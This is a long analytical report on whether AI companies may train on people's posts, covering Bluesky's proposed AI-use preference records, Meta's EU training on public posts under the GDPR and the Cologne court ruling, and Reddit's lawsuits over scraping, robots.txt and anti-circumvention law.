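Each category has three possible values. "True" means Alice is willing, and "false" means the collector should leave her out. Under the proposal, people assembling AI training data are expected to honour any refusal they come across, whether they scrape web pages or take the data in bulk through the protocol. A missing answer, as here for bridging and bulk datasets, counts as "undefined", and the collector decides for itself. The dates show when Alice last changed her mind, so a collector can tell whether she refused before or after it copied her posts.

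On Mastodon, the fortieth server's robots.txt file governed its copy of Alice's post. The record solves this problem by attaching the preference to her account, where a collector who finds her post in any app can look it up. However, Connected Places explains that this one preference applies to every app on the protocol, so Alice can't offer her long technical articles for training and withhold her jokes. Bluesky left preferences for individual apps or posts to a later version.

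The lookup also requires knowing who wrote the post. Suppose Alice has refused AI training but stated no preference about bulk datasets, and a researcher decides to include her posts in a public dataset for studying how news spreads. A company then downloads the dataset to train a chatbot. The company can check Alice's record and drop her posts if the dataset identifies accounts, as van Strien's did, but not if the researcher has anonymised it. Anonymising a dataset is usually considerate, but here the researcher would also have to remove everyone who refused AI training first, or warn later users that some authors had refused.

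### The undefined default

Most people will never open the settings page, so their records will contain no preference. Connected Places therefore argues that the default matters more than the available choices. Even if one in twenty of Bluesky's 44.8 million users answered the AI question, a generous assumption, about 42.6 million accounts would remain undefined. A collector would comply with the proposal whether it treated undefined as permission and used all of those accounts or treated it as refusal and used none.

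Bluesky did not choose a default because the protocol also serves people who use other companies' apps and may never have dealt with Bluesky. Setting a default for them would make Bluesky more central to a network that is meant to have no centre. Separate defaults for each app would avoid this, but users would face the same questions in every app they tried. Connected Places sees a drawback in each option, including leaving the value undefined, which passes the decision to organisations that want the data and are likely to put their own interests first.

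I think that criticism is right about who ends up deciding, though "undefined" accurately describes someone who has never answered the question. Connected Places also says that people can't be forced to choose. But an app could ask everyone who signs up, which would shrink the undefined group without Bluesky answering for anyone.

### An invitation to scrape?

Many users also disliked the proposal, and some saw it as a reversal of Bluesky's earlier assurances that it would not train AI on their posts or sell their data to advertisers, according to a TechCrunch report republished by BusinessGhana. "Oh, hell no!" one wrote, adding that the beauty of the platform had been that it did not share information. Some of the alarmed users had left X because it trained AI on their posts.

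Jay Graber, then Bluesky's chief executive, replied that generative AI companies were already scraping public data from across the web, including from Bluesky, where everything "is public like a website is public". The proposal gave them no new access. Molly White, who writes the newsletter Citation Needed, found it weird that people were attacking Bluesky for trying to add a consent signal to scraping that was already happening.

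Graber and White were right about access, but the users' suspicion had some basis, because offering a way to refuse changes how other people can interpret silence. Before the proposal, Bluesky users who said nothing about AI training had no setting where they could state a preference. Once a setting exists, a company can point out that a user could have refused and didn't, even if the user had never heard of the setting.

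White's own criticism was that the signal relies on scrapers to act in good faith, when some AI companies had already ignored robots.txt or used pirated material. White still called the proposal a good technical foundation on which someone could later build enforcement, but wished that groups proposing such signals would say more about how enforcement might work. Bluesky had said that the signal carried ethical weight but was not legally enforceable.

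### Finer categories, and who defines them

People discussing the proposal soon asked for more than four categories. Some, for example, wanted to treat open-source AI differently from proprietary AI. Bluesky put these requests off, saying that such distinctions are notoriously hard to draw and that it was not in the best position to lead a consensus on them.

In April 2026 the developer Nick Gerakines proposed replacing the single AI field with four. "Training" covers building or adjusting a model with someone's posts. "Inference" covers looking posts up to answer a question, without changing the model. "Synthetic content" includes imitating a person's style. "Embedding" means turning text into numbers that a search tool can compare, a use that Proposal 0008 leaves out of its AI category. Users could then let a chatbot find and use a post but refuse to let anyone train on it, a choice they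 can't express with a single AI field.

Gerakines also added exceptions, so a user could set a default for the whole account and publish a separate record for one company or one type of content, such as posts. A company would look first for an exception that names it, then for one covering the type of content, and finally at the account's default. Any answer missing from an exception would come from the default.

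Two exceptions in Gerakines's own example records conflict. In one, a user who refuses training by default allows a particular AI company to train. In the other, the same user refuses every AI use of their posts. Both apply when that company wants to train on the posts. Gerakines recommends leaving such conflicts unresolved in the first version and letting the company apply whichever exception it finds first. The company looks for its own name first, so it would apply the permission. The user may have wanted that, or may have meant to keep the posts away from everyone.

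Splitting the AI field also creates more settings that users can leave undefined. In the example default, the user answers three of the four questions and leaves embedding undefined, so each company again follows its own policy on embedding.

Aaron Steven White agreed that Gerakines's version is an improvement but responded that longer lists will always fall short. Someone might want to permit web archives, forbid commercial AI training, and let academic researchers use their photos to fine-tune an existing model but not to pre-train a new one. Proposal 0008 can record the first preference, but it can record the second only as a refusal of all generative AI, and it can't record the third. Even with Gerakines's version, someone still has to decide whether each new distinction belongs on the official list, and archivists, academic researchers and people who license content would all draw the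 lines differently.

Building on another developer's suggestion, White proposes instead letting communities write their own vocabularies and publish translations between them, noting what each translation loses. A preference would state the action, the material, the purpose and, where it matters, who is acting. The vocabulary would also specify which actions include others. If it specifies that training includes copying data into a training set, a program can infer that a user who forbids training also forbids the copying.

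This would let people say much more, but somebody still has to specify that training includes fine-tuning. In the version White sketches, programs treat any connection missing from the vocabulary as false. If the vocabulary's writers forget a connection, or a company invents a technique they hadn't thought of, the user's prohibition doesn't cover it. White acknowledges this and suggests that programs could instead treat missing connections as unknown, then ask the user or apply a fallback, but that would bring back the undefined default in another form. I expect a company that had to interpret thousands of vocabularies would be tempted to ignore most of them, so a short list that everyone understands may protect more people than a precise one.

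### What had shipped by December 2026

Proposal 0008 had reached the demonstration stage. Newbold's *ATProto User Intents / AI-PREF Demo* let people save a preference record with "demo" in its name, and came with a modified copy of the Bluesky app that passed the preference on to web crawlers. In July 2026, a forum user called posth.me complained in *Proposal: standard.site.declaration* (2026) that the AT Protocol still had no standard way to discover declarations about content, including AI usage preferences.

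Bluesky had meanwhile released a preference record for recommendation feeds. Bell (2026), in *Bluesky has a new setting to help you avoid accidentally going viral*, reported in August on a switch that stops Discover, Bluesky's recommendation feed, from showing a user's posts to people who don't already follow them. The app publishes the choice as a record on the account. Other feeds decide whether to honour it, though Bluesky recommends that general recommendation feeds do. This design is very close to that of Proposal 0008, so technical difficulty can't explain the lack of an AI setting.

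Another switch hides a user's posts from logged-out visitors to Bluesky's website, and Bluesky also asks search engines not to index the pages. The switch keeps logged-out crawlers from collecting the posts through the website, but the posts still go out on the firehose, which is a faster way to collect them. Other apps receive only a label with a request to hide the posts too. Neither switch lets users state a preference about AI training.

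The protocol now supported limited audiences, but the Bluesky app hardly offered them. On 1 December 2026, AT Protocol's *The Spaces Public Beta is Now Live* introduced "spaces", gated areas whose owners decide which people and apps may enter. Relays don't rebroadcast what people put there, so it never reaches the firehose. Within a day, more than 1,300 host servers supported spaces, and the photo-sharing app Grain already had groups built on them.

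Ordinary Bluesky users could not yet do much with spaces. In *Atproto spaces alpha updates*, Newbold (2026) wrote on 21 November that the app would not get a group or community feature in December. Three days later, the independent guide *What are Spaces on Bluesky?* (2026) noted that Bluesky had not announced private posts or private accounts, and that existing posts would stay public. The app has had group chats for up to 50 people since June, but posts remain public. In *Getting Ready for the Spaces Public Beta*, the AT Protocol team said it would start promoting spaces-based apps to the general public in early 2027.

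A space protects its contents from AI training far better than a preference record could, because an outsider's program receives nothing. But the contents are not encrypted, and every person and app with access can read all of them. A family sharing photos can know everyone it lets in, but the designers also expect communities with millions of members, and a collector could join one of those like anybody else and copy everything.

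## Meta in Europe: training on posts marked public

Meta holds everything people post on Facebook and Instagram, but it has said that in Europe it trains AI only on public posts. People who set their posts to public to reach readers therefore also make them available for training, unless they object. Regulators and a German court have had to decide whether data protection law allows this.

### What Meta uses and how to refuse

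On 10 June 2024, Meta announced its plan to train AI on Europeans' public posts, and it meant to start on 26 June. Meta's *Building AI Technology for Europeans in a Transparent and Responsible Way* (2024) lists public posts, public comments, and public photos with their captions as examples of the training data. The privacy group noyb, led by the activist Max Schrems, had already complained to 11 national regulators, according to ABC News' *Facebook owner Meta seeks to train AI model on European data*. The Irish Data Protection Commission, the regulator responsible for Meta in the EU, also raised concerns, and Meta postponed the training.

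Meta tried again in April 2025, when it announced in *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* that it would train on public posts and comments by adults in the EU, and on people's conversations with its assistant, Meta AI. It excluded private messages with friends and family, and public data from the accounts of people under 18. In March 2026 Meta clarified that it may train on private messages if anyone in the chat, not only the person who wrote them, shares them with its AI features.

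"Public posts and comments" included profile pictures, activity in public groups, Marketplace reviews, and photos, videos and audio with their metadata, according to the Cologne court that later heard a challenge from the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW. The judgment is available from the association. Meta set no earliest date for the material, and it told Facebook users by email that it would use all the public information they had shared since opening their accounts.

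Meta notified users in the app and by email, with a link to an objection form. It promised to honour every objection, including those from 2024, and said people could object at any time. Meta had said in 2024 that if people objected before training began, it would not use their data in that round or later ones. But Hamburg's data protection authority, HmbBfDI (2025), warned that an objection cannot undo training that has already used someone's data. Training began on 27 May 2025, so users had about six weeks to keep their existing posts out entirely.

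Users can also keep their posts out of training by changing the visibility setting. A Facebook user can make all past public posts non-public with a single command, which Mastodon doesn't allow. An Instagram user has to make the whole account private. Either change loses the user readers, while submitting the form lets them refuse training and keep a public audience. Bluesky's proposal would have offered the same choice, but only as a request to outside collectors. Meta collects the posts itself, so it can apply each refusal directly.

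### The legitimate-interests test

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, protects information about identifiable people even after someone publishes it. To use personal data, a company needs one of the legal grounds in the regulation. Consent is one, but Meta relies on another, "legitimate interests", which does not require it to ask people first.

In September 2024, the Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, how this ground applies to AI models. The Board answered in December with Opinion 28/2024 (EDPB, 2024). A company has to satisfy three conditions to rely on this ground.

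Meta must first have a legitimate interest, meaning one that is lawful, clearly stated and real rather than speculative. Developing a conversational assistant can qualify.

Using the personal data must also be necessary, meaning that the data serves the purpose and no less intrusive method would achieve it. A company fails this test if it could reach the same goal with a model that involves no personal data. The amount of data used also matters to the test.

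Finally, the company has to weigh its interest against the interests and rights of the people concerned. The outcome depends heavily on what those people could reasonably expect when the company collected their data. The Board tells regulators to consider whether the data was public, how the person and the company are connected, what privacy settings the service offers, and whether people know that their data is online. A post's visibility setting is therefore evidence of what its author expected, but it isn't conclusive. A paragraph in a privacy policy isn't conclusive either, because the Board says that giving people the legally required information is not enough to make them expect a particular use.

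The Board also says that large-scale, indiscriminate collection can harm people even if it reveals no secrets, because they may feel watched and start censoring themselves.

If the balancing test goes against the company, it can add safeguards to change the result, such as masking names, leaving a gap between collecting the data and using it, or offering an unconditional opt-out. For companies that scrape the web, the EDPB lists respecting robots.txt, a file that a New York court compared to a "keep off the grass" sign, among the possible safeguards. Whether a company respects the file can therefore affect whether its scraping is lawful in Europe, at least where the pages contain personal data.

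Anyone whose data a company uses on this ground may object under Article 21 of the GDPR, a right separate from the opt-out in European copyright law. The objection has to rest on the person's particular situation, and the company can override it by showing compelling reasons. Meta has promised to honour every objection made through its form, which goes further than Article 21 requires.

Meta overstated the Board's opinion when it said that the opinion "affirmed that our original approach met our legal obligations". The Board accepted that legitimate interests can justify training, but left the assessment of individual cases to national regulators. It also cited a 2023 judgment in an earlier case about Meta. In that judgment, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, doubted that "product improvement" could outweigh users' rights, given the scale of the processing and the fact that users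 could not reasonably expect it.

### The Cologne ruling

Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer association for the state of North Rhine-Westphalia, asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne on 12 May 2025 to stop the training. The judges held a hearing on 22 May and refused the request the next day, four days before Meta was due to start. Because the proceedings were urgent, the judges made only a summary assessment. Meta had to show that its version of the facts was more likely true than not, and the judges could not refer questions to the Court of Justice.

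The association relied partly on the Digital Markets Act, which restricts how the largest platforms combine personal data from different services. The judges held that putting fragments of Facebook and Instagram data into one training set was not "combining" them, because Meta wasn't linking each person's Facebook data to their Instagram data. They acknowledged that some German legal scholars disagree.

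On data protection, the judges readily accepted Meta's interest in an assistant adapted to regional customs. The association argued that the training was unnecessary, since Meta could use anonymised or synthetic data, or only people's conversations with Meta AI. The judges saw no sufficiently reliable alternative, at least from what they could establish in urgent proceedings. They added that scraping the wider web would intrude more on people, because Meta's safeguards would not work there. The ruling therefore gives only limited support to a company that scrapes posts from platforms it doesn't run.

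The balancing test was harder. In Meta's favour, the posts were already visible to everyone and searchable, so training would not usually expose anybody to new social or professional consequences. But the judges recognised that models can memorise personal data, that their workings are opaque, and that data can be removed later only to a limited extent.

The judges weighed several safeguards in Meta's favor. Meta used only public material from adults' accounts and removed some identifying details, such as addresses and number plates, according to a summary on the legal site Mondaq. Users could hide their posts or submit the form, and the judges thought six weeks gave them enough time to decide.

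The judges decided that only people who posted after 26 June 2024, the date on which Meta had first planned to start, had to expect their posts to be used for training. They thought that training a general-purpose model went far beyond the product improvements earlier users might have anticipated. Hamburg's regulator would have set the date at 27 May 2025. The judges inferred these expectations from Meta's announcement and from how familiar AI was to the public, without relying on any survey of users. Meta had shown that large AI companies routinely scrape the web, but the judges thought that a possibly abusive practice does not shape what people are entitled to expect.

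This finding could have protected most of what is on Facebook, yet it did not change the result.

| Material | Could the person expect training? | Who can keep it out? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user's own public posts since 26 June 2024 | Yes | The user | Training allowed |
| A user's own older public posts | No | The user | Training allowed |
| Material about someone else | The court did not rely on expectations | Only the account holder, and sometimes nobody | Training allowed |

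Users did not expect their older posts to be used for AI training, but the judges held that the opportunity to object made up for this. They conceded that ordinary users can hardly assess the technical questions involved, but replied that anyone in doubt was free to object. That is a fair answer for people who read the notice and hesitated, but it doesn't help those who missed it.

The judges' treatment of sensitive data is more surprising. Article 9 of the GDPR forbids using data about matters such as health, religion or political opinions unless an exception applies, and the training set was certain to contain such data. Under the Court of Justice's case law, a single sensitive item can bring a whole dataset under the ban if the company collects all the items together and cannot separate them when collecting them.

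One exception covers information that people have "manifestly made public" about themselves. The judges applied it to users' public posts about themselves but not to their posts about other people, because only the person concerned can give up this protection.

The judges drew on a 2019 Court of Justice ruling on search engines to decide how the ban on processing sensitive data applies to information about other people. Search engines also handle such data without looking for it, and the ban applies to them only after the person concerned has asked for removal. The judges thought the same rule should apply to AI training that does not target sensitive data. They reasoned that otherwise nobody in Europe could train generative AI on very large datasets, which EU lawmakers could hardly have wanted when they passed an AI Act meant to make Europe a leader in trustworthy AI. They acknowledged that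 the main proceedings might require a reference to the Court of Justice.

The law firm Freshfields (2025) called the dismissal convincing, while the summary on Mondaq predicted criticism of how the court dealt with sensitive data and minors.

### A public post from 2012

Suppose Alice, then an adult, wrote a public Facebook post in 2012 about her treatment for depression. Meta's plan covers the post. Under the Cologne judges' reasoning, Meta's interest prevails because Alice could have objected in the spring of 2025, even though she had no reason in 2012 to expect AI training. It doesn't help her that the post is about her health, because she made that information public herself.

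So Alice's protection depends on her seeing a notification. If she saw it and submitted the form before 27 May 2025, Meta would leave her post out. If she objects now, she can expect protection only in later training. Meta told the court that it would not reuse data in future training runs after such an objection, and the judges thought that the information would then gradually fade. They understood the training to cover only active accounts. If Alice abandoned Facebook years ago, she would be unlikely to see a notification, but her post should be excluded anyway.

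Now suppose Alice was 16 when she wrote the post. Meta excludes the accounts of people under 18, but she is now about 30, so that exclusion doesn't cover her account. Meta's wording leaves it unclear whether her teenage posts are included. Its announcement refers to content "shared by adults", which suggests that they are excluded, but its email refers to everything public since she opened the account, which suggests the opposite.

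In Meta's defence, the form takes Alice little effort, strangers could already find the post, and one post among billions is unlikely to reappear word for word in a chatbot's answer. But the judges themselves found that she could not have anticipated this use. When she chose "public" in 2012, or left the setting alone, the setting was about who could read the post. Thirteen years later Meta treated it as making the post available for training, and Alice had to act if she disagreed.

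### A photograph of someone without an account

Bob has never used Facebook, but a friend publicly posts a photo of him in a hospital bed, with his name in the caption. Meta doesn't notify Bob about the training, because it sends those notifications to its users. He can't change the photo's visibility, and only the friend's objection would keep it out of the training data. If Bob's sports club had posted the photo, nobody could object, because the objection form isn't available for institutional accounts. The club could still stop showing the photo publicly.

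The judges accepted that people in Bob's position may have no way to prevent the use of their data. They also considered children's photographs, which parents, schools and kindergartens post publicly. They still ruled for Meta because they considered the intrusion fairly slight, reasoning that a detail that appears only once in an enormous dataset will probably get lost in it. That is plausible for one photo, but less so for someone whose friends post about him constantly.

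The photo also reveals something about Bob's health that he did not make public. Under the court's reasoning, the ban on using sensitive data takes effect only when Bob asks to have his data removed from the post or the training set, which he can't do unless he knows the photo exists.

The comparison with search engines is weak here. Bob can search for his own name, find the page and ask the search engine to stop linking to it, but he can't search Meta's training set. If Meta has already trained on the photo, a request also can't fully remove its influence. The judges recognised this second problem, but their solution still depends on Bob making a request. This point in the ruling most needs an answer from the Court of Justice.

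### The regulators, noyb and Grok

Ireland's Data Protection Commission let the training go ahead after Meta made changes. Its *DPC statement on Meta AI* lists the changes that followed its recommendations: clearer notices, an easier form that also works inside the apps, a longer notice period, and information on how to make all published posts private. The Commission also told Meta to report in October 2025 on whether its safeguards were working. The Cologne judges took this as support for their decision, although the request for a report may mean that the Commission had not reached a final view.

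Hamburg's regulator was more sceptical. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), citing press reports, wrote that the regulator had opened urgent proceedings and wanted to keep Meta from training on data about people in Germany for at least three months. At the Cologne hearing, however, the regulator agreed that Meta had a legitimate interest and that using the data was necessary in principle. It dropped the idea of urgent proceedings after the ruling, according to Moos (2025) in *Update Datenschutz*.

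noyb threatened Meta with legal action in May 2025. Its basic objection is that companies should have to ask people before using their data for AI. An opt-out leaves the work to users, and Article 21 guarantees one only in specific cases. Schrems adds that for decades people heard that their data was safe and would at worst help to target advertisements. The cases of Alice and Bob bear out part of this criticism. Alice did have a choice, but only if she noticed it, and Bob had none.

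The Data Protection Commission has been tougher on X. In 2024 the Commission went to the Irish High Court after X had begun training its chatbot Grok on European users' public posts. X then agreed to stop using the posts it had collected for this purpose between May and August. On 11 April 2025, three days before Meta's announcement, the Commission opened a formal inquiry into whether X's use of public posts to train Grok had been lawful and transparent. Meta also wanted to use public posts, but it took its plan to the regulator and waited before training on them.

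### The proposed change to the GDPR

EU lawmakers may settle some of these questions before the Court of Justice does. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital law. The part that amends the AI Act has been in force since July 2026. A separate part would amend the GDPR and is not yet law. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its position on that part on 21 October 2026.

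Under the Council's new Article 88bis, companies could rely on legitimate interests to use personal data to develop and operate AI. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that the balancing test would still apply because it is part of that legal ground. Companies would also have to provide safeguards and allow objections, whichever legal ground they used.

noyb's *AI* (2026) reads the same article very differently. In noyb's view, it would create an automatic assumption that an AI company's interest outweighs people's rights, and the Council's references to safeguards and objections would add nothing, because those duties already exist. noyb also stresses that the article would cover data people entered decades ago, and people who were never customers of the company.

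Companies would not need consent under either Cornelißen's or noyb's reading of the change. If Cornelißen is right, the change would mostly write into law what the Cologne judges had already accepted, and a company with weak safeguards could still fail the balancing test. If noyb is right, the test would lose most of its force, and a company would have much less reason to offer a form as generous as Meta's because it would no longer need one to pass.

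The Council's text also covers sensitive data, where the Cologne ruling is most vulnerable. Companies could not collect such data deliberately, though a residue could end up in a training set incidentally. A company that found some would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. This would help Bob in one respect, because Meta would have to act if it found the hospital photo, even if he had never asked. How much it helped would depend on how hard companies had to look for such data.

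The Commission had also wanted to narrow the definition of personal data. Lexie White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Council kept the existing definition but added a rule on pseudonymised data, in which codes or other substitutes replace names. Such data would not count as personal for a recipient who cannot identify the people in it. A company that bought Alice's posts without her name might try to rely on this rule, but it would have trouble while the original posts were public, since anyone could find her by entering a sentence from one into a search engine.

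noyb says Germany supported the Council's position, but Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. Germany's reported complaints were about cookie rules, trade secrets and the lack of an impact assessment, so it may have opposed the package without objecting to the article on AI.

The European Parliament expects to adopt its position in February 2027, and only then can it begin negotiating the final text with the Council and the Commission. Its political groups were still far apart in early October, according to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026).

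## Reddit's lawsuits: whether terms and technical barriers bind scrapers

Reddit, a network of discussion forums, licenses its users' posts to some AI companies and sues others for taking them. Users generally keep the copyright in their posts, according to Search Engine World's *Reddit's DMCA Case Against Scrapers Survives, Despite Google's Earlier Loss*. But when they accept the user agreement, they give Reddit a licence to publish the posts and to let other companies use them. Google reportedly pays Reddit about $60 million a year under its licensing deal, according to Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026).

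Reddit's *Motion to Remand* (2025) describes the company as the steward of one of the largest collections of human conversation, from technical advice to deeply personal support groups. Reddit protects users' interests in some ways, such as by requiring its licensees to delete posts that users delete. But it also wants AI companies to pay for posts, and payment doesn't matter to a user who would rather those companies didn't have the post at all.

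Reddit's users own their posts, which limits what Reddit can sue for. In the United States, only a copyright's owner or someone with an exclusive licence can sue for infringement. Reddit's licence is not exclusive, so it needs another legal ground for posts it did not write itself. Its case against the AI company Anthropic relies on its user agreement and related state-law claims. Its case against SerpApi and Perplexity relies mainly on a federal law about bypassing technical barriers.

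### The claims against Anthropic

In June 2025 Reddit sued Anthropic in a state court in San Francisco. It alleged that Anthropic had scraped posts to train its Claude models, and that its bots had visited the site more than 100,000 times after the company said it had stopped them. At a hearing in March 2026, Anthropic's lawyer agreed with the judge that Reddit's user agreement lets bots onto the site but forbids scraping, according to *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* (Rijo, 2026).

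Reddit also accused Anthropic of failing to respect users' deletions. Reddit's licences require partners to delete posts that users remove, as Shopifreaks' *Reddit's DMCA case against SerpApi and Perplexity survives dismissal* (2026) explains. A company that scrapes without a licence has not agreed to do this, and nobody tells it when a post is deleted.

By late September 2026, Anthropic had not yet had to answer these allegations on the merits and had instead argued about which court should hear the case. In July 2025 it moved the dispute to federal court, arguing that Reddit was really complaining about copying, which federal copyright law governs. It saw "no qualitative difference" between Reddit's claims and copyright claims, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Tries to Keep Reddit Scraping Row in Federal Court*. Anthropic's lawyer described the contract that Reddit says the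 company broke as "an allegation of a bargain".

The choice between contract and copyright could decide the case. Fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's permission, is a defence to copyright infringement but not to breach of contract. AI companies have used it with some success in lawsuits over books. The intellectual property lawyer Vivek Jayaram told Bloomberg Government that Reddit was avoiding copyright claims because infringement is harder to prove.

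Reddit's lawyers defend the distinction by comparing the site to a bookshop. They argue that whether Anthropic may steal books from a shop is a separate question from whether it may train a model on books it acquired lawfully. The comparison is fair in that people can object to how a company obtained something, whatever it did afterwards. But unlike a bookseller whose stock is stolen, Reddit doesn't own most of the posts and still has all of them after a scraper copies them. Its losses have to be of other kinds, such as server load, the licence fee it didn't receive or the promises to users that it could no longer keep.

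### Copyright preemption and the extra element

Section 301 of the federal Copyright Act prevents states from creating their own versions of copyright. It displaces, or "preempts", a state-law claim if the material is of a kind that copyright covers and the claimant asserts a right equivalent to one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights, such as the right to copy or distribute the work.

A claim does not meet the second condition if it requires proof of an "extra element" that makes it different in kind from a copyright claim. If a website's terms only forbid copying its articles, suing under them looks a lot like suing for infringement. If the terms also forbid overloading the servers, a company could break that rule without keeping any of the text, so the rule protects something copyright doesn't.

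In March 2026, Judge Trina Thompson applied this test and found that Reddit's posts were the kind of material that copyright covers, but that each of the five claims had an extra element. The table draws on Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* and Rijo's account of the order.

| Claim | What Reddit accuses Anthropic of | Extra element |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Scraping against the user agreement | The agreement limits how visitors may access the site and protects its infrastructure |
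| Unjust enrichment | Profiting unfairly from Reddit's platform | Anthropic allegedly bypassed safeguards and misrepresented what it was doing |
| Trespass to chattels (interference with property, here the servers) | Intruding on the servers and impairing them | The alleged bypassing of safeguards |
| Tortious interference with contract | Disrupting the agreement between Reddit and its users | Reddit had promised to protect users' privacy |
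| Unfair competition | Unlawful, unfair and deceptive business conduct | Trespass, interference, unfair advantage and a false public claim |

The interference claim comes closest to what a user might complain about. It concerns users' privacy rights, which Reddit had promised by contract to protect, as the law firm Crowell & Moring explains in *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims Not Preempted* (2026). Someone who deletes a post about an addiction probably cares much more about whether it is gone than about the right to reproduce it.

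The false claim in the last row concerns robots.txt. Reddit says Anthropic publicly claimed to honour robots.txt files while ignoring Reddit's. If that is true, the file could matter legally because of what Anthropic said about it. A company that never mentioned robots.txt would not face this accusation, so the law would give companies some reason to avoid making such promises.

Judge Thompson's order sent the case back to state court without deciding whether Anthropic did anything wrong. The judge wrote that the user agreement bound Anthropic and that Anthropic had knowingly disrupted Reddit's relationships with its users, but those statements rest on Reddit's allegations. Anthropic also had the harder task at this stage, since federal judges must send a case back if they doubt that they have jurisdiction.

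Whether Reddit's terms bind a scraper is therefore still an open question. Reddit says that its agreement and privacy policy govern every visitor, human or bot. To win its contract claim, it must persuade the state court that Anthropic accepted the agreement, even though a crawler can open a public page without creating an account or clicking anything. Anthropic may also raise its copyright preemption argument again. Reddit's own motion distinguishes preemption as an ordinary defence from preemption as a reason to move a case to federal court, which requires an exceptional showing.

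### X v. Bright Data

An earlier ruling, which Reddit's motion cites, shows how that defence might succeed. X, formerly Twitter, sued Bright Data, which scraped public posts and sold them. X's terms forbade scraping, as Reddit's do. In May 2024 Judge William Alsup, of the same federal district court in California, dismissed the case.

Judge Alsup held that federal copyright law overrode X's claims about scraping and selling posts. X's users owned their posts and had given X only a non-exclusive licence. Alsup reasoned that if X could forbid everyone else from copying those posts, it would have something close to a copyright in other people's material. It could then prevent copying that fair use allows, or charge for it. X's claims about access to its systems failed because X had not adequately alleged that the access caused any harm.

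Thompson asked whether each claim contained an extra element, while Alsup asked whether enforcing X's terms would obstruct the system Congress had created. A claim can pass Thompson's test and fail Alsup's, so *Bright Data* is a more serious obstacle for Reddit than the March order suggests. The facts are also similar, since Reddit, like X, sells access to posts its users own. Reddit's best reply is probably that it also alleges broken promises about deletion and a false statement about robots.txt, which have little to do with who may copy a post.

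Courts have disagreed on whether copyright law displaces Reddit's unjust enrichment claims. In California, Thompson let the claim against Anthropic survive because the company had allegedly bypassed safeguards. In New York, the judge in Reddit's case against SerpApi and Perplexity dismissed the claim, deciding that bypassing safeguards added no extra element to distinguish it from a copyright claim. *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling* (Sookman, 2025) reports that copyright law also displaced a publisher's unjust enrichment claim against OpenAI in another New York case.

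*Bright Data* leaves the right to refuse copying with the people who own the posts. To enforce that right, an author would have to discover that a scraper had copied a particular post, register the copyright before suing, and then overcome a fair use defence. Hardly anyone will do that for a comment, even one about something as personal as a divorce. Scrapers therefore face very little resistance if the platform can't object on users' behalf.

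### Section 1201 and the robots.txt ruling

Reddit's second legal argument relies on section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which bans circumventing access controls and providing tools or services for doing so. This argument doesn't depend on whether a scraper agreed to anything. Congress wrote the section with pirated DVDs and software in mind, but companies have since invoked it over printer ink and garage door openers.

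A circumvention claim requires a technical measure that "effectively" controls access to a copyrighted work, which means that getting in normally requires some information, process or treatment, applied with the copyright owner's authority. The defendant must also have circumvented the measure or supplied the means to do so. A password on an online novel easily qualifies as such a measure, but it is harder to show that a measure on a public web page does, because anyone can read the page.

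The statutory definition explains why the publisher Ziff Davis failed to persuade the court that section 1201 covers robots.txt. A server delivers a password-protected page only after the visitor supplies the password, but it delivers a page covered by robots.txt whether or not the crawler has read the file. Sookman treats whether ignoring the file amounts to circumvention as a separate question, though it is hard to see how it could when there is no barrier to get past. Stein (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, let several of Ziff Davis's other claims proceed.

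Section 1201 helps a website only if the site obstructs crawlers, and even a clear request to stay away doesn't count. Two lawsuits over a Google system called SearchGuard have tested how much of an obstacle is enough and who has to authorise it.

### One barrier, two lawsuits

Google introduced SearchGuard in January 2025 to detect and block automated searches. SerpApi sells Google's search results in bulk to other businesses. According to Google, SerpApi gets past SearchGuard by making its automated searches look human.

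Reddit sued first, in New York in October 2025. In its complaint, Reddit (2025) alleged that three scraping companies, SerpApi, Oxylabs and AWMProxy, took Reddit's posts from Google's results because Reddit had blocked them from its own site. It claimed that in two weeks of July 2025 they had opened almost three billion results pages containing Reddit material. The fourth defendant was Perplexity, whose AI search engine answers questions using material from the web. Reddit says it created a test post that only Google's search engine could crawl, and that the post's contents soon appeared in Perplexity's answers.

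Perplexity allegedly added the snippets to a database that its system draws on to answer questions, which is different from training a model on them. Nick Gerakines's proposal for Bluesky would let users allow one use and refuse the other, but section 1201 doesn't distinguish between them because it concerns how a company gained access to the content.

SerpApi answers that it never accessed Reddit's website. SerpApi's *Reddit's lawsuit is a dangerous attempt to expand platform power* points out that Reddit's complaint is about Google's results pages, where anyone can read the same snippets for free. Techdirt's *Reddit's 'AI Scraping' Lawsuit Is An Attack On The Open Internet* (2025) opposes the suit just as strongly. The objection has some force, since Reddit is asking a court to punish people for getting past Google's barrier around text that mostly belongs to neither Google nor Reddit.

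Google sued SerpApi in California in December 2025, making claims very similar to Reddit's. Chief Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed Google's claims on 20 July 2026, and Judge Paul Engelmayer allowed most of Reddit's claims to proceed on 31 July.

| Question | Google v. SerpApi, July ruling | Reddit v. SerpApi and Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a copyrighted work behind the barrier? | Not in ordinary results as Google described them, but sometimes in the panels beside them | Plausibly, in snippets of Reddit posts |
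| Did the owners authorise the barrier? | Google gave no facts to show it | Plausibly, through the user agreement and Reddit's deal with Google |
| Does making automated searches look human count as circumvention? | Yes, as alleged | Yes, as alleged |
| Can a company sue over works it doesn't own? | Yes | Yes |
| Result | All claims dismissed, some permanently | Main claims proceed |

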